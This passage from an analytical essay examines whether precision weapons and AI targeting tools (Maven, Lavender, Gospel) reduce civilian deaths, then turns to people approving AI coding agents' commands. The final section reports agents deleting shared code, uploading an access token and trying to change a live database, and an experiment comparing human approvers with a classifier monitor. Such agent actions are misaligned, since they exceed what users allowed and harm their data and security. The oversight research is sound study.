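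The intelligence was much less accurate than the bombs. American forces located leaders partly by intercepting satellite phones, whose reported positions were accurate only to within 100 metres. On 7 April 2003, they used such an intercept to aim four 2,000-pound bombs at a house in the Mansur district of Baghdad, where they thought Saddam Hussein was in a meeting. The bombs had a published accuracy of 13 metres. The strike killed about 18 civilians, and Saddam Hussein survived.

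Better guidance could hardly have helped. According to Conetta, a 2,000-pound bomb kills or destroys almost everything within 35 metres. Suppose that the caller could be anywhere within 100 metres of the reported position and that one bomb hits that position exactly. The chance that the caller is within 35 metres of it is (35/100)², or about 12%. The bomb would therefore usually miss the caller and hit whoever was at the reported position. Several bombs spread over the area would be more likely to hit the caller, but they would also destroy more homes.

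The speed of strikes added to the risk to civilians. The Mansur strike took 45 minutes from the first report to the explosion, and a Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that this was too little time for an adequate collateral damage estimate. Officers praised the quick response, but the ability to strike within the hour also let them attack before they had finished assessing the risk.

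Commanders were also slow to learn from the failures. An officer at US Central Command, which ran the war, told Human Rights Watch that the process for assessing strike damage was "broken" because it couldn't keep up with the fighting. A bomb that hits its aim point can also count as a success even if it kills the wrong people. In Afghanistan, according to TIME's *Afghan Civilian Deaths*, the Air Force's daily summaries described every mission as a success for nearly three years up to 2008, while the air campaign was killing more and more civilians.

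Later wars produced similar mistakes. In 2021, The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in its air war against the Islamic State (ISIS). None of the assessments included a finding of wrongdoing. In Ramadi, Iraq, American forces saw a man drag a heavy object into an ISIS fighting position and struck the building. The object was a child, who died. In another case, they struck a car they thought contained a bomb. It was carrying a couple and their two children away from the fighting, and the strike killed the family and three other civilians. In both cases the weapons seem to have worked, but people had misread what they saw.

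Officials admitted to the reporter Azmat Khan that the military had not analysed these assessments together to look for patterns (*The Civilian Casualty Files*, 2021). A Central Command spokesman said that mistakes happen even with the best technology and that the military tries to learn from them (The Vibes, *Pentagon documents reveal ‘deeply flawed’ US air war*, 2021). The military seems unlikely to learn much without comparing cases. The files can't show how often guided weapons kill civilians, because they leave out strikes that nobody reported as harmful.

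### More strikes and riskier targets

Accurate weapons can also change which attacks commanders are willing to make. Conetta argues that air forces use up the safety gained from accuracy by attacking targets that put civilians at more risk. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University project, similarly argues that smaller bombs let armed forces strike in more densely populated places.

In an invented example, a strike in open country kills 0.2 civilians on average and a strike in a city kills 2. If 5% of strikes are in cities, the overall average is 0.29. If commanders respond to new weapons by raising the share of strikes in cities to 21%, the average is still about 0.29, even though the weapons halve the deaths from both kinds of strike.

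The Basra strike shows how this could happen. It killed 17 civilians in a crowded residential area, probably with a 500-pound bomb, the smallest guided bomb available at the time. A smaller one might have spared the families next door, and an officer told Human Rights Watch that the US military needed such weapons. But smaller bombs would also have let commanders approve strikes on houses they had previously ruled out.

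Requiring a senior official's approval did not stop the riskiest strikes that officers proposed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to authorize any strike that planners expected to cause more than 30 civilian casualties. Officers proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld approved them all, according to press reports cited by the Project on Defense Alternatives. The requirement may have had more effect earlier, since planners had already dropped or modified many targets with high casualty estimates.

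Amos Fox, a retired US Army officer, uses the term "precision paradox" for the gap between the promise of precision strikes and their results. The National Interest's *Are Smart Bombs Actually Killing More Civilians?* summarises one way precision can increase harm on this view. A precise strike may fail to achieve its aim, so commanders order more strikes and perhaps a ground operation, and the total damage can then exceed what conventional weapons would have done at the start. Fox calls the paradox a "cautionary heuristic", and it does not measure how often this happens.

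By Conetta's totals, American forces used more than 70,000 munitions in Afghanistan and more than 150,000 in Iraq and Syria from 2001 to 2020. These figures can't show how many of the attacks would have happened without guided weapons. The Project on Defense Alternatives also compares the roughly 50,000 fighters and civilians who died in American operations from the 1991 Gulf War to early 2004 with the roughly 2,000 who died in the 14 years before. That comparison is misleading as evidence about weapons, because the earlier period begins just after the Vietnam War. The think tank itself stresses how often a country goes to war and for what aims.

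Drones provide better evidence that a convenient weapon encourages people to use it. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) reports that Barack Obama's administration authorized drone strikes outside declared war zones at ten times the rate of the previous administration. Obama said the "machinery of it started becoming too easy". Drones were attractive partly because they were accurate, but also because they put no pilot at risk.

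If accurate weapons lead to more strikes, total harm can rise while harm per strike falls, just as total violations can rise while the rate of violations falls. For example, a hypothetical air force might carry out 1,000 strikes a year and kill an average of 0.4 civilians per strike, or 400 in total. If new weapons halve the deaths per strike to 0.2 but commanders triple the number of strikes to 3,000, total deaths rise by 50%, to 600.

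Who is right depends on what would have happened without the extra 2,000 strikes. If nothing would have replaced them, the new weapons led to 200 more deaths. But if the strikes replaced artillery attacks that would have killed 0.5 civilians each, the toll with the old weapons would have been 1,400, so the new ones saved 800 lives. Meilinger's argument relies on this kind of substitution. Ground fighting caused the vast majority of civilian deaths in the 2003 invasion, according to Human Rights Watch, so an air strike that makes a ground assault unnecessary could well save lives. But Sewall reports that Air Force analysts found that air power was used more in Afghanistan and Iraq when there were more ground operations, and that civilian casualties in Afghanistan were also higher then.

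Officials and researchers also disagree about whether drones cause less harm per strike. Obama said that they caused civilian casualties at a far lower rate than conventional war, but the researchers Zenko and Wolf called the belief that drones do less collateral damage than piloted aircraft "simply untrue", according to E-International Relations. The analyst Larry Lewis found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were more likely to harm civilians than strikes by crewed aircraft. The research organisation CNA also reports that data from Pakistan and Afghanistan point to more civilian casualties than official statements suggested. Because crewed aircraft also fire guided weapons, any difference is more likely to come from the missions, the crews' training or the rules than from guidance itself.

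### New rules for the same weapons

Rules of engagement are orders that limit when and how forces may attack, and they are usually stricter than the law. When commanders change these rules but keep the same weapons, we can learn more about the rules' effect by comparing casualties before and after the change than by comparing different wars.

NATO changed its rules several times during the Kosovo campaign. After attacks on a railway bridge on 12 April and a convoy on 14 April killed civilians, commanders told pilots not to attack military vehicles that were mixed in with civilian ones. In mid-May, the United States stopped using cluster bombs, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. After a midday attack on a bridge in Varvarin killed civilians on 30 May, NATO commanders ruled out attacks on bridges in daylight, at weekends, on market days and on holidays.

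Human Rights Watch thinks the cluster bomb ban reduced civilian harm, and the last confirmed deaths from these weapons were on 13 May. However, British aircraft kept dropping them until at least 4 June without another confirmed death, so the ban can't fully explain why confirmed deaths stopped. Where the bombs fell probably mattered too. Late in the campaign, NATO bombed more intensely and used a smaller share of guided weapons, but the number of deadly incidents per strike seems to have stayed about the same. Much of the extra bombing was in parts of Kosovo where few people remained.

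In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal issued a tactical directive to the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. It told commanders to limit air support against houses and other places where civilians were likely to be, and allowed air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds only under narrow conditions. The directive addressed the situations in which strikes had most often harmed civilians. Nearly all of the documented incidents in 2006 and 2007 had involved troops in combat, and the Air Force analysts found that strikes on buildings were more likely to harm civilians, presumably because crews can't see who is inside.

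Raman and colleagues cite research suggesting that McChrystal's policy of restraint saved civilians but led to more American casualties, and they say the policy soon failed because of those casualties. Sewall, who did fieldwork in Afghanistan, disputes that protecting civilians necessarily puts troops in more danger. Some protective measures surely don't, but withholding an air strike from a unit under fire probably does.

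The United States loosened its rules in Afghanistan in 2017, and civilian deaths from air strikes rose over the next two years. The number of strikes also rose steeply, so the increase in deaths doesn't show whether each strike became more dangerous.

The most detailed evidence comes from American drone strikes in Pakistan. At first, officials needed only "reasonable certainty" about a strike, a standard that allowed for some civilian casualties. Obama's policy required near certainty both that they had identified the target and that no civilian would be harmed. He announced this policy in May 2013, but officials told Raman and colleagues that they had started to apply it earlier, and the researchers date the change to July 2011. Their figures come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which compiled news reports and official statements. Deaths per strike below are total deaths divided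 by total strikes.

| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Strikes per month | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths | 607 | 90 |
| Civilian deaths per month | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Average share of the dead who were not civilians | 69% | 95% |

Civilian deaths per month fell to about a seventh of their earlier level. Strikes per month fell by a factor of 1.6 and deaths per strike by a factor of 4.3, so most of the improvement came from the drop in deaths per strike.

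This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the policy, because the earlier period includes the first years of the drone campaign, when strikes were much less discriminating. Strikes killed 81 civilians in October 2006 alone. Raman and colleagues therefore estimated how much deaths dropped at the cutoff itself, given the trends on either side. They found a drop of about 12 deaths a month, or 2 per strike. By their most cautious calculation, chance alone would produce a monthly drop this large about 7% of the time, or 14% with a wider window of data. They found no clear break when they looked at individual strikes instead of monthly totals.

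The choice of date adds to the doubt. Raman and colleagues picked July 2011 partly because the data showed a break there, and testing for a drop where one is already visible makes the result look stronger than it is. A single strike may also have had a large influence on the result, because the method gives the most weight to the months closest to the cutoff. War on the Rocks describes a March 2011 attack in which a drone fired two missiles at a tribal council in Datta Khel and killed dozens of people.

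Better equipment and more staff could also explain part of the decline. According to War on the Rocks, the United States was deploying more capable drones, hiring more analysts and training more operators in these years. Such gradual improvements wouldn't cause a sudden drop, but the evidence for a sudden drop is too weak to rule them out. The rule probably saved lives, because it required officials to reject strikes they would previously have approved, but the researchers' estimate of 320 is much less certain.

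Lushenko argues that requiring near certainty in counterterrorism strikes does not reduce security. In support of this, neither the number of strikes nor the number of militants killed dropped suddenly at the cutoff. However, the average number of militants killed per month fell from about 32 before the cutoff to about 17 after it. The stricter rule may have caused some of that decline, or there may have been fewer important targets left.

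### Civilian deaths and violations of the law

An attack that kills civilians does not always break the laws of war. According to Human Rights Watch (2003), attackers must take all feasible precautions, and the civilian harm they expect must not exceed the military gain. Just Security stresses that legality depends on what commanders knew or should have known when they approved the attack, so a strike can be lawful even if it kills many people whose presence nobody could have known about.

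The importance of the target also affects how much harm the law permits. The Project on Defense Alternatives quotes a military lawyer who had approved targets that could have led to some 3,000 civilian casualties but had questioned others that put fewer than 20 civilians at risk. The number of casualties alone would not show which targets the lawyer thought lawful.

In the Kosovo war, half of the civilian deaths and a third of the deadly incidents resulted from attacks on targets that Human Rights Watch considered illegitimate or questionable. One was the headquarters of Serbian state radio and television in Belgrade. NATO hit the building it intended to hit, but Human Rights Watch argued that the building was not a lawful target because it made no direct contribution to the military effort. NATO used only guided weapons against Belgrade, yet the city had as many deadly incidents as any other.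 Guided weapons can help an air force avoid hitting neighboring buildings, but they don't change whether the target itself is lawful. Human Rights Watch concluded that NATO had violated the laws of war, but it found no evidence of war crimes, which are the most serious violations.

Some violations become visible only across many strikes. Human Rights Watch argued that continuing to attack Iraqi leaders after repeated strikes had failed and killed civilians could amount to a failure to take all feasible precautions. A lawyer who reviewed any one of the 50 strikes on its own might have missed this.

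To calculate C, the rate at which commanders follow these rules, researchers would need to know what each commander knew, what alternatives were available and how much the target mattered. Armed forces usually keep this information secret. Civilian deaths are a better guide to compliance with Obama's near-certainty rule, since officials were supposed to approve only strikes that they expected to kill no civilians. Even then, a death could result from bad luck when officials had followed the rule.

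### Disputed counts

Governments and independent investigators often disagree about how many civilians have died. American officials acknowledged 20 to 30 incidents of collateral damage in the Kosovo campaign, while Human Rights Watch confirmed 90 incidents in which civilians died. Yugoslavia's government, which had an incentive to overstate the toll rather than understate it, claimed at least 1,200 civilian deaths and as many as 5,000, while Human Rights Watch could confirm about 500. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) notes that the Yugoslav foreign ministry claimed several thousand deaths in one report but listed only about 400 in a more detailed one.

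Investigators also have to work out who killed the victims. Yugoslavia blamed NATO bombs for 95 deaths at Dubrava prison in Kosovo. Human Rights Watch found that the bombs had killed about 19 prisoners, and that guards and security forces had executed at least 76 others after the attack.

Counts of civilian deaths that rely on news reports can differ widely, even when neither side in the war does the counting. American Journalism Review describes two academic studies of the first months of the Afghan war. One estimated 1,000 to 1,300 civilian deaths by the start of January 2002, while the other counted 3,767 by early December 2001. Neither separated careful reporting from unchecked second-hand claims.

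Visits to strike sites can reveal that far more strikes killed civilians than official figures show. Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 air strikes in one area of northern Iraq and interviewed witnesses and military officers. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, one strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the Pentagon's claimed rate. The official rate was therefore about one in 155, or 0.6%, close to Meilinger's figure for Afghanistan. The sample covers only one area, and the rate may have been lower elsewhere. But the finding suggests that a rate below 1% may be due as much to a lack of investigations on the ground as to a low number of civilian deaths.

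Official counts are likely to be too low because aircraft cameras can't see people inside a building, the military seldom interviews survivors, and unreported deaths never enter the files. The New York Times investigation found hundreds of civilian deaths missing from the Pentagon's documents, according to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*. Independent investigators can count too many civilian deaths if they mistake fighters for civilians. Human Rights Watch dropped eight reported incidents in Yugoslavia because it couldn't verify them or the dead turned out to be soldiers or paramilitaries.

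Civilian deaths from strikes in Pakistan clearly fell, even though the totals are uncertain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimates, which Bennett-Jones reports, range from 416 to 953 civilian deaths in the 371 strikes before Obama's speech in May 2013, and from zero to six in the 42 strikes after it. With July 2011 as the cutoff, the lowest estimate for the earlier period is 7.7 civilian deaths a month, and the highest for the later period is 2.8. Uncertainty about individual strikes therefore can't explain the decline, although it makes the number of lives saved hard to estimate.

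Even a complete casualty count would leave out some of the harm. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* describes research that used mobile phone data from Yemen and found that American drone strikes drove many civilians from their homes even when the strikes killed no civilians.

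## AI support for choosing military targets

Armed forces now use AI to help choose targets for their guided weapons. The software recommends and a commander decides, so q is again how often the advice matches the law, r is how often commanders follow good advice, and w is how often they follow bad advice.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish decision support systems from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it at once, while the same mistake by a decision support system does harm only if a person acts on it. Preventing that harm therefore depends largely on whether people catch the system's mistakes.

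### Software and law at each step

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It belongs to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and trained software to recognise objects in drone footage. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield in the 2026 war. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed a weapon and direction of attack.

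International humanitarian law puts a duty on the people who plan or approve the attack at each step:

| Step | What the software can do | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Pick out vehicles, buildings or people in images and intercepted messages | Distinction: attack only fighters and military objectives. Precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target |
| Scoring them | Rank candidates by importance or by how likely they are to be military | Distinction: in case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian |
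| Estimating civilian harm | Estimate how many people are within range of the blast | Proportionality: don't attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage |
| Proposing weapons and timing | Match a weapon, unit and direction of attack to the target | Precautions: choose the means that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian |

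These duties appear in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but its core duties bind both countries as customary law.

Whether a photograph shows a tank is a factual question. Proportionality is much harder to automate because someone must also judge whether the military gain is worth the estimated civilian deaths. Taylor Woodcock argues in *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2024) that software is unfit to recommend whether an attack is proportionate because its way of reaching an output is too unlike this legal reasoning.

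### Why software might improve compliance

People make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. An American strike in Afghanistan in 2015 killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, and another in 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children (Crootof, 2026). Targeting software should be compared with this record rather than with perfect compliance.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, proposes software that would look for civilians and protected sites instead of enemies. It could warn a crew that people had walked into the area since planners made their casualty estimate, or recognise the emblem on a hospital roof. Such a warning resembles a drug-interaction alert and would have the same weakness of depending on an up-to-date list. Just Security points out that no clear standard exists for measuring American compliance with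 the rules on protected emblems.

Software can also read far more reports than a team of analysts, and it doesn't get tired or angry, though the officer who approves the strike may still be angry after an attack on their own side. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy describes research on tools that help people manage their emotions when they make decisions. Greipl is sceptical of claims that targeting software is neutral, but thinks that AI could do a lot to protect civilians, mostly in decisions made well before an attack.

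Greipl and Wen Zhou take a similar view in an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation that promotes the laws of war. According to Dorsey's summary in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), they accept that software can give valuable input on whether a target is lawful but say that it should never replace human judgment.

Some military lawyers view AI targeting support more favourably. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, argued in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that using AI to find targets is not unlawful in itself, and that legality depends on how people use the results. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) discusses AI as a possible answer to the difficulties of counterfire (shooting back at enemy artillery) and applies the ordinary principles of the law of war to it. Counterfire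 is probably one of the easier cases for software, because firing identifies a gun as a military target.

### Why software might worsen compliance

The doctors and students described earlier often followed wrong advice, and Greipl expects automation bias to be worse under the pressure of targeting decisions. One of Greipl's examples is software that flags people as threats based on how they walk. It could flag a civilian with a disability because its training data included nobody who moved that way. An officer who already expected that result is unlikely to notice the mistake.

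A faster pace makes targets harder to check. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. She says the ability to cross-check is eroding. If a proper check takes one analyst half an hour (an invented figure), 1,000 targets need about 60 analysts on eight-hour shifts and 5,000 need more than 300. A force that does not hire the extra analysts must leave most of the new targets unchecked, check them all more quickly or strike only some of them.

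Dorsey's main worry is that a number will replace legal judgment. Armed forces already use cutoffs for expected civilian casualties, such as the threshold of 30 above which a strike needed Rumsfeld's approval in 2003. Suppose the cutoff is ten and the software predicts eight deaths. A busy commander may conclude that the strike is lawful, though eight deaths would be excessive if the target were a single lookout. Dorsey describes AI as the next step in an older trend towards quantification. Software didn't create the cutoffs, but it makes them easier to rely on by producing estimates quickly.

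Responsibility can also be spread across so many people that nobody checks the output. Developers may tolerate errors because they expect an analyst to review the output, while the analyst assumes that the developers tested the system and that a commander will look again. Dorsey reports that people often treat errors in these systems as non-critical for this reason. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can end up passively approving what the system produces.

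Klonowska and Woodcock, in *Rhetoric and Regulation*, object to asking whether people or machines perform better, because people change how they work once they have the machine. They also think accuracy scores create misleading expectations. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad conditions. Newer models may do much better, but identifying an object correctly doesn't establish that attacking it is lawful.

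In 2019, American special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. During the raid, the Maven software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people wrongly treated it as a threat.

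### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The most serious allegations about targeting software concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They come mainly from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *"Lavender"*, published by +972 Magazine in April 2024. The officers had served in the war and spoke anonymously. They described a system called the Gospel, which recommended buildings to attack, and another called Lavender, which scored how likely people were to belong to an armed group.

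According to these officers:

- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.
- The military checked a sample of several hundred, found that about 90% were correct, and then approved the general use of the list.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.
- In the first weeks of the war, the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

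The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and military directives. It also said that it assesses each strike individually and doesn't carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

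Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the military's records. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use the Israeli case to argue that such systems now help identify, select and nominate targets and can displace meaningful human involvement. Their case study relies on reported use, so it doesn't independently confirm the officers' accounts. The military's statement could also be partly consistent with those accounts, because a database that cross-references sources can still produce a ranking, and a rule that requires independent verification doesn't show that officers followed it.

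If the officers are right about the 20-second check, the error rate in the strikes would have stayed close to the software's 10%. Confirming that a target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker or a man with the same name as a militant. The 10% figure may itself be too low or too high, since it depends on how the military defined membership of an armed group and on who judged the sample.

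The limit on civilian deaths is a separate matter, because people set it. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 gave mid-ranking Israeli officers far more leeway than in earlier wars, letting them risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its methods remained lawful.

The limit on bystander deaths could matter more than errors in the list. Suppose that 100 strikes each kill the person on the list, that 10 of those people are civilians, and that each strike also kills three bystanders (an invented average). The strikes would kill 310 civilians. A perfect list would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 40 of them. Stricter limits that cut the average to one bystander would save 200, even with the flawed list.

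The software can also contribute to civilian deaths by increasing the number of strikes. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 fighting, compared with the 50 a year the military had once produced. A loose limit on civilian deaths per strike does more harm when the target list is long, and a long list of junior militants is of little use to commanders if the limit rules out bombing their homes. Because the effects of the software and the rules multiply, individual deaths can't be attributed to just one of them.

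### Maven in Somalia

The US military introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm, has counted alleged American strikes there since 2007, which allows a comparison of the periods before and after Maven. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from Shabibi's investigation. The deaths are minimum counts, and the third row shows deaths per strike.

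| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by a factor of 1.3. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but this could be due to chance because there were so few strikes in the first period.

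The rules changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed Obama's near-certainty requirement there. Donald Bolduc, who then commanded American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The looser rules were in force for about nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. A better comparison would separate those months from the earlier ones.

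Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures don't show that Maven increased harm either, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The figures also don't support a Palantir spokesperson's claim to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

### The school in Minab

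The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the war. On the first morning, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026). The intended target appears to have been a Revolutionary Guard base next to the school. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used highly accurate guided weapons and that these did not stray.

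In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The American military had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. It opened an investigation in March but has not published the results.

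Journalists have reported different parts of what investigators found:

- Bloomberg reported that the unpublished Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, as Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, recounts. It also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
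- The Los Angeles Times reported that officials had missed an analyst's note about changes at the site, and that the military's systems did not share data, according to The Decoder.
- Sources who spoke to Semafor blamed people and not AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

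These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. If the database still listed the school as part of the base, software that used it would recommend the wrong target, and so might an analyst working from the same entry. This is a failure of q, like the hospital software with an old list of forbidden drugs. Comparing recent images with older ones should have caught the error. Overreliance on AI would explain why nobody made that comparison, but so would a shortage of staff. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that human error is hard to separate from the software because the software shapes the information people see.

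The US government had also weakened its protections for civilians before the war. A Pentagon programme launched in 2022 required planners to map where civilians were and study the risks to them in depth. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, broadened the categories of target and lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the team responsible for reducing civilian harm at Central Command, which ran the war, shrank from ten people to one.

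A fully staffed team might well have found the school even with Maven in use, or a depleted one might have missed it without Maven. One strike is not enough evidence to tell. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A second program could have caught the Minab error if it had compared new images with old ones, but not if it had used the same outdated entry.

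### Experiments on military tasks

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest controlled study of automation bias in a national-security task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving suggestions that they believed came from a human analyst or an AI. The researchers varied how thoroughly they said the AI had been tested.

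People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests a short introduction to AI could make officers trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training them, so a course might have a different effect.

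The participants were also members of the public, and their task, identifying aircraft, had a factual answer. It resembles the first step of targeting but does not involve judging proportionality. Paul Lushenko surveyed American officers at war colleges about their trust in AI-enabled weapons, but did not test how they respond to a wrong recommendation. Officers might do better than the public because of their training, or worse because they are used to acting quickly on reports from others. Experience did not reliably protect radiologists or airline pilots from similar errors.

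### Records that would allow a comparison

No armed force has published a comparison of how well its officers follow the law with and without targeting software, and the records needed for one may not exist. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped find the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

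To measure C, the rate of compliance, investigators would need the following for every proposed target, including those that commanders rejected:

- whether staff used AI, which version, what it recommended and how old its data were
- what the analyst thought before seeing the recommendation, and how long the check took
- the limits on civilian harm in force that day, and who had authority to approve the strike
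- the civilian harm and military advantage that the commander expected
- what investigators later found at the site, including whether the target was what the commander thought it was

Independent lawyers with security clearance could then judge whether a random sample of decisions was lawful, given what the commander knew or should have known, without being told whether AI was involved. If they found 90% of decisions lawful without the software, they would need about 680 decisions made with it and 680 made without it to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 85%. The war in Iran included far more strikes than that, but almost all of them used Maven, so there is hardly any comparison group. An armed force could create one by introducing new software in some units before others, under the same rules of engagement.

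Replaying old cases would be quicker and would put nobody at risk. Serving officers could review real target files without software, with software, or with software containing planted errors, such as a database entry that still lists a school as part of a base. This would measure r, w and the unaided baseline separately, as the prescribing experiment did with medical students. Researchers would also have to vary the time allowed, because officers with an hour for each file may catch errors they would miss in 20 seconds.

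## People approving the actions of AI agents

Researchers have already planted errors in the work of people who supervise AI coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that does programming tasks by running commands and editing files. Before they act, many agents show a person an approval prompt, which is a request for permission. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode that shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

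Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent finds a folder that seems to hold temporary files and proposes a command to delete it. The program then displays the command and waits for the developer to approve it. The agent deletes the folder if the developer approves and has to try something else if not. A developer can face decisions like this dozens or hundreds of times a day.

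The rule is that the developer should not approve dangerous commands, such as those that destroy data, leak passwords or go beyond what the developer asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's incident log in which agents deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, or tried to change the structure of a live database.

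A permission prompt in effect recommends saying yes, because the agent has already chosen the command and the work stops until the person answers. In the notation of the first section, q is the share of proposed commands that are safe and w is the chance that the person allows a dangerous one. Refusing a safe command wastes time but doesn't break the rule, so the expected number of violations in N requests is N(1 − q)w. If the agent would otherwise run every command, prompts can only reduce violations, unless people rely on them and neglect other protections such as backups.

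### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic measured w in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

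Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands past the classifier in its "auto mode", a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic's head-to-head figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
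| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, almost no more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so people seem to have had trouble with the same commands as the software.

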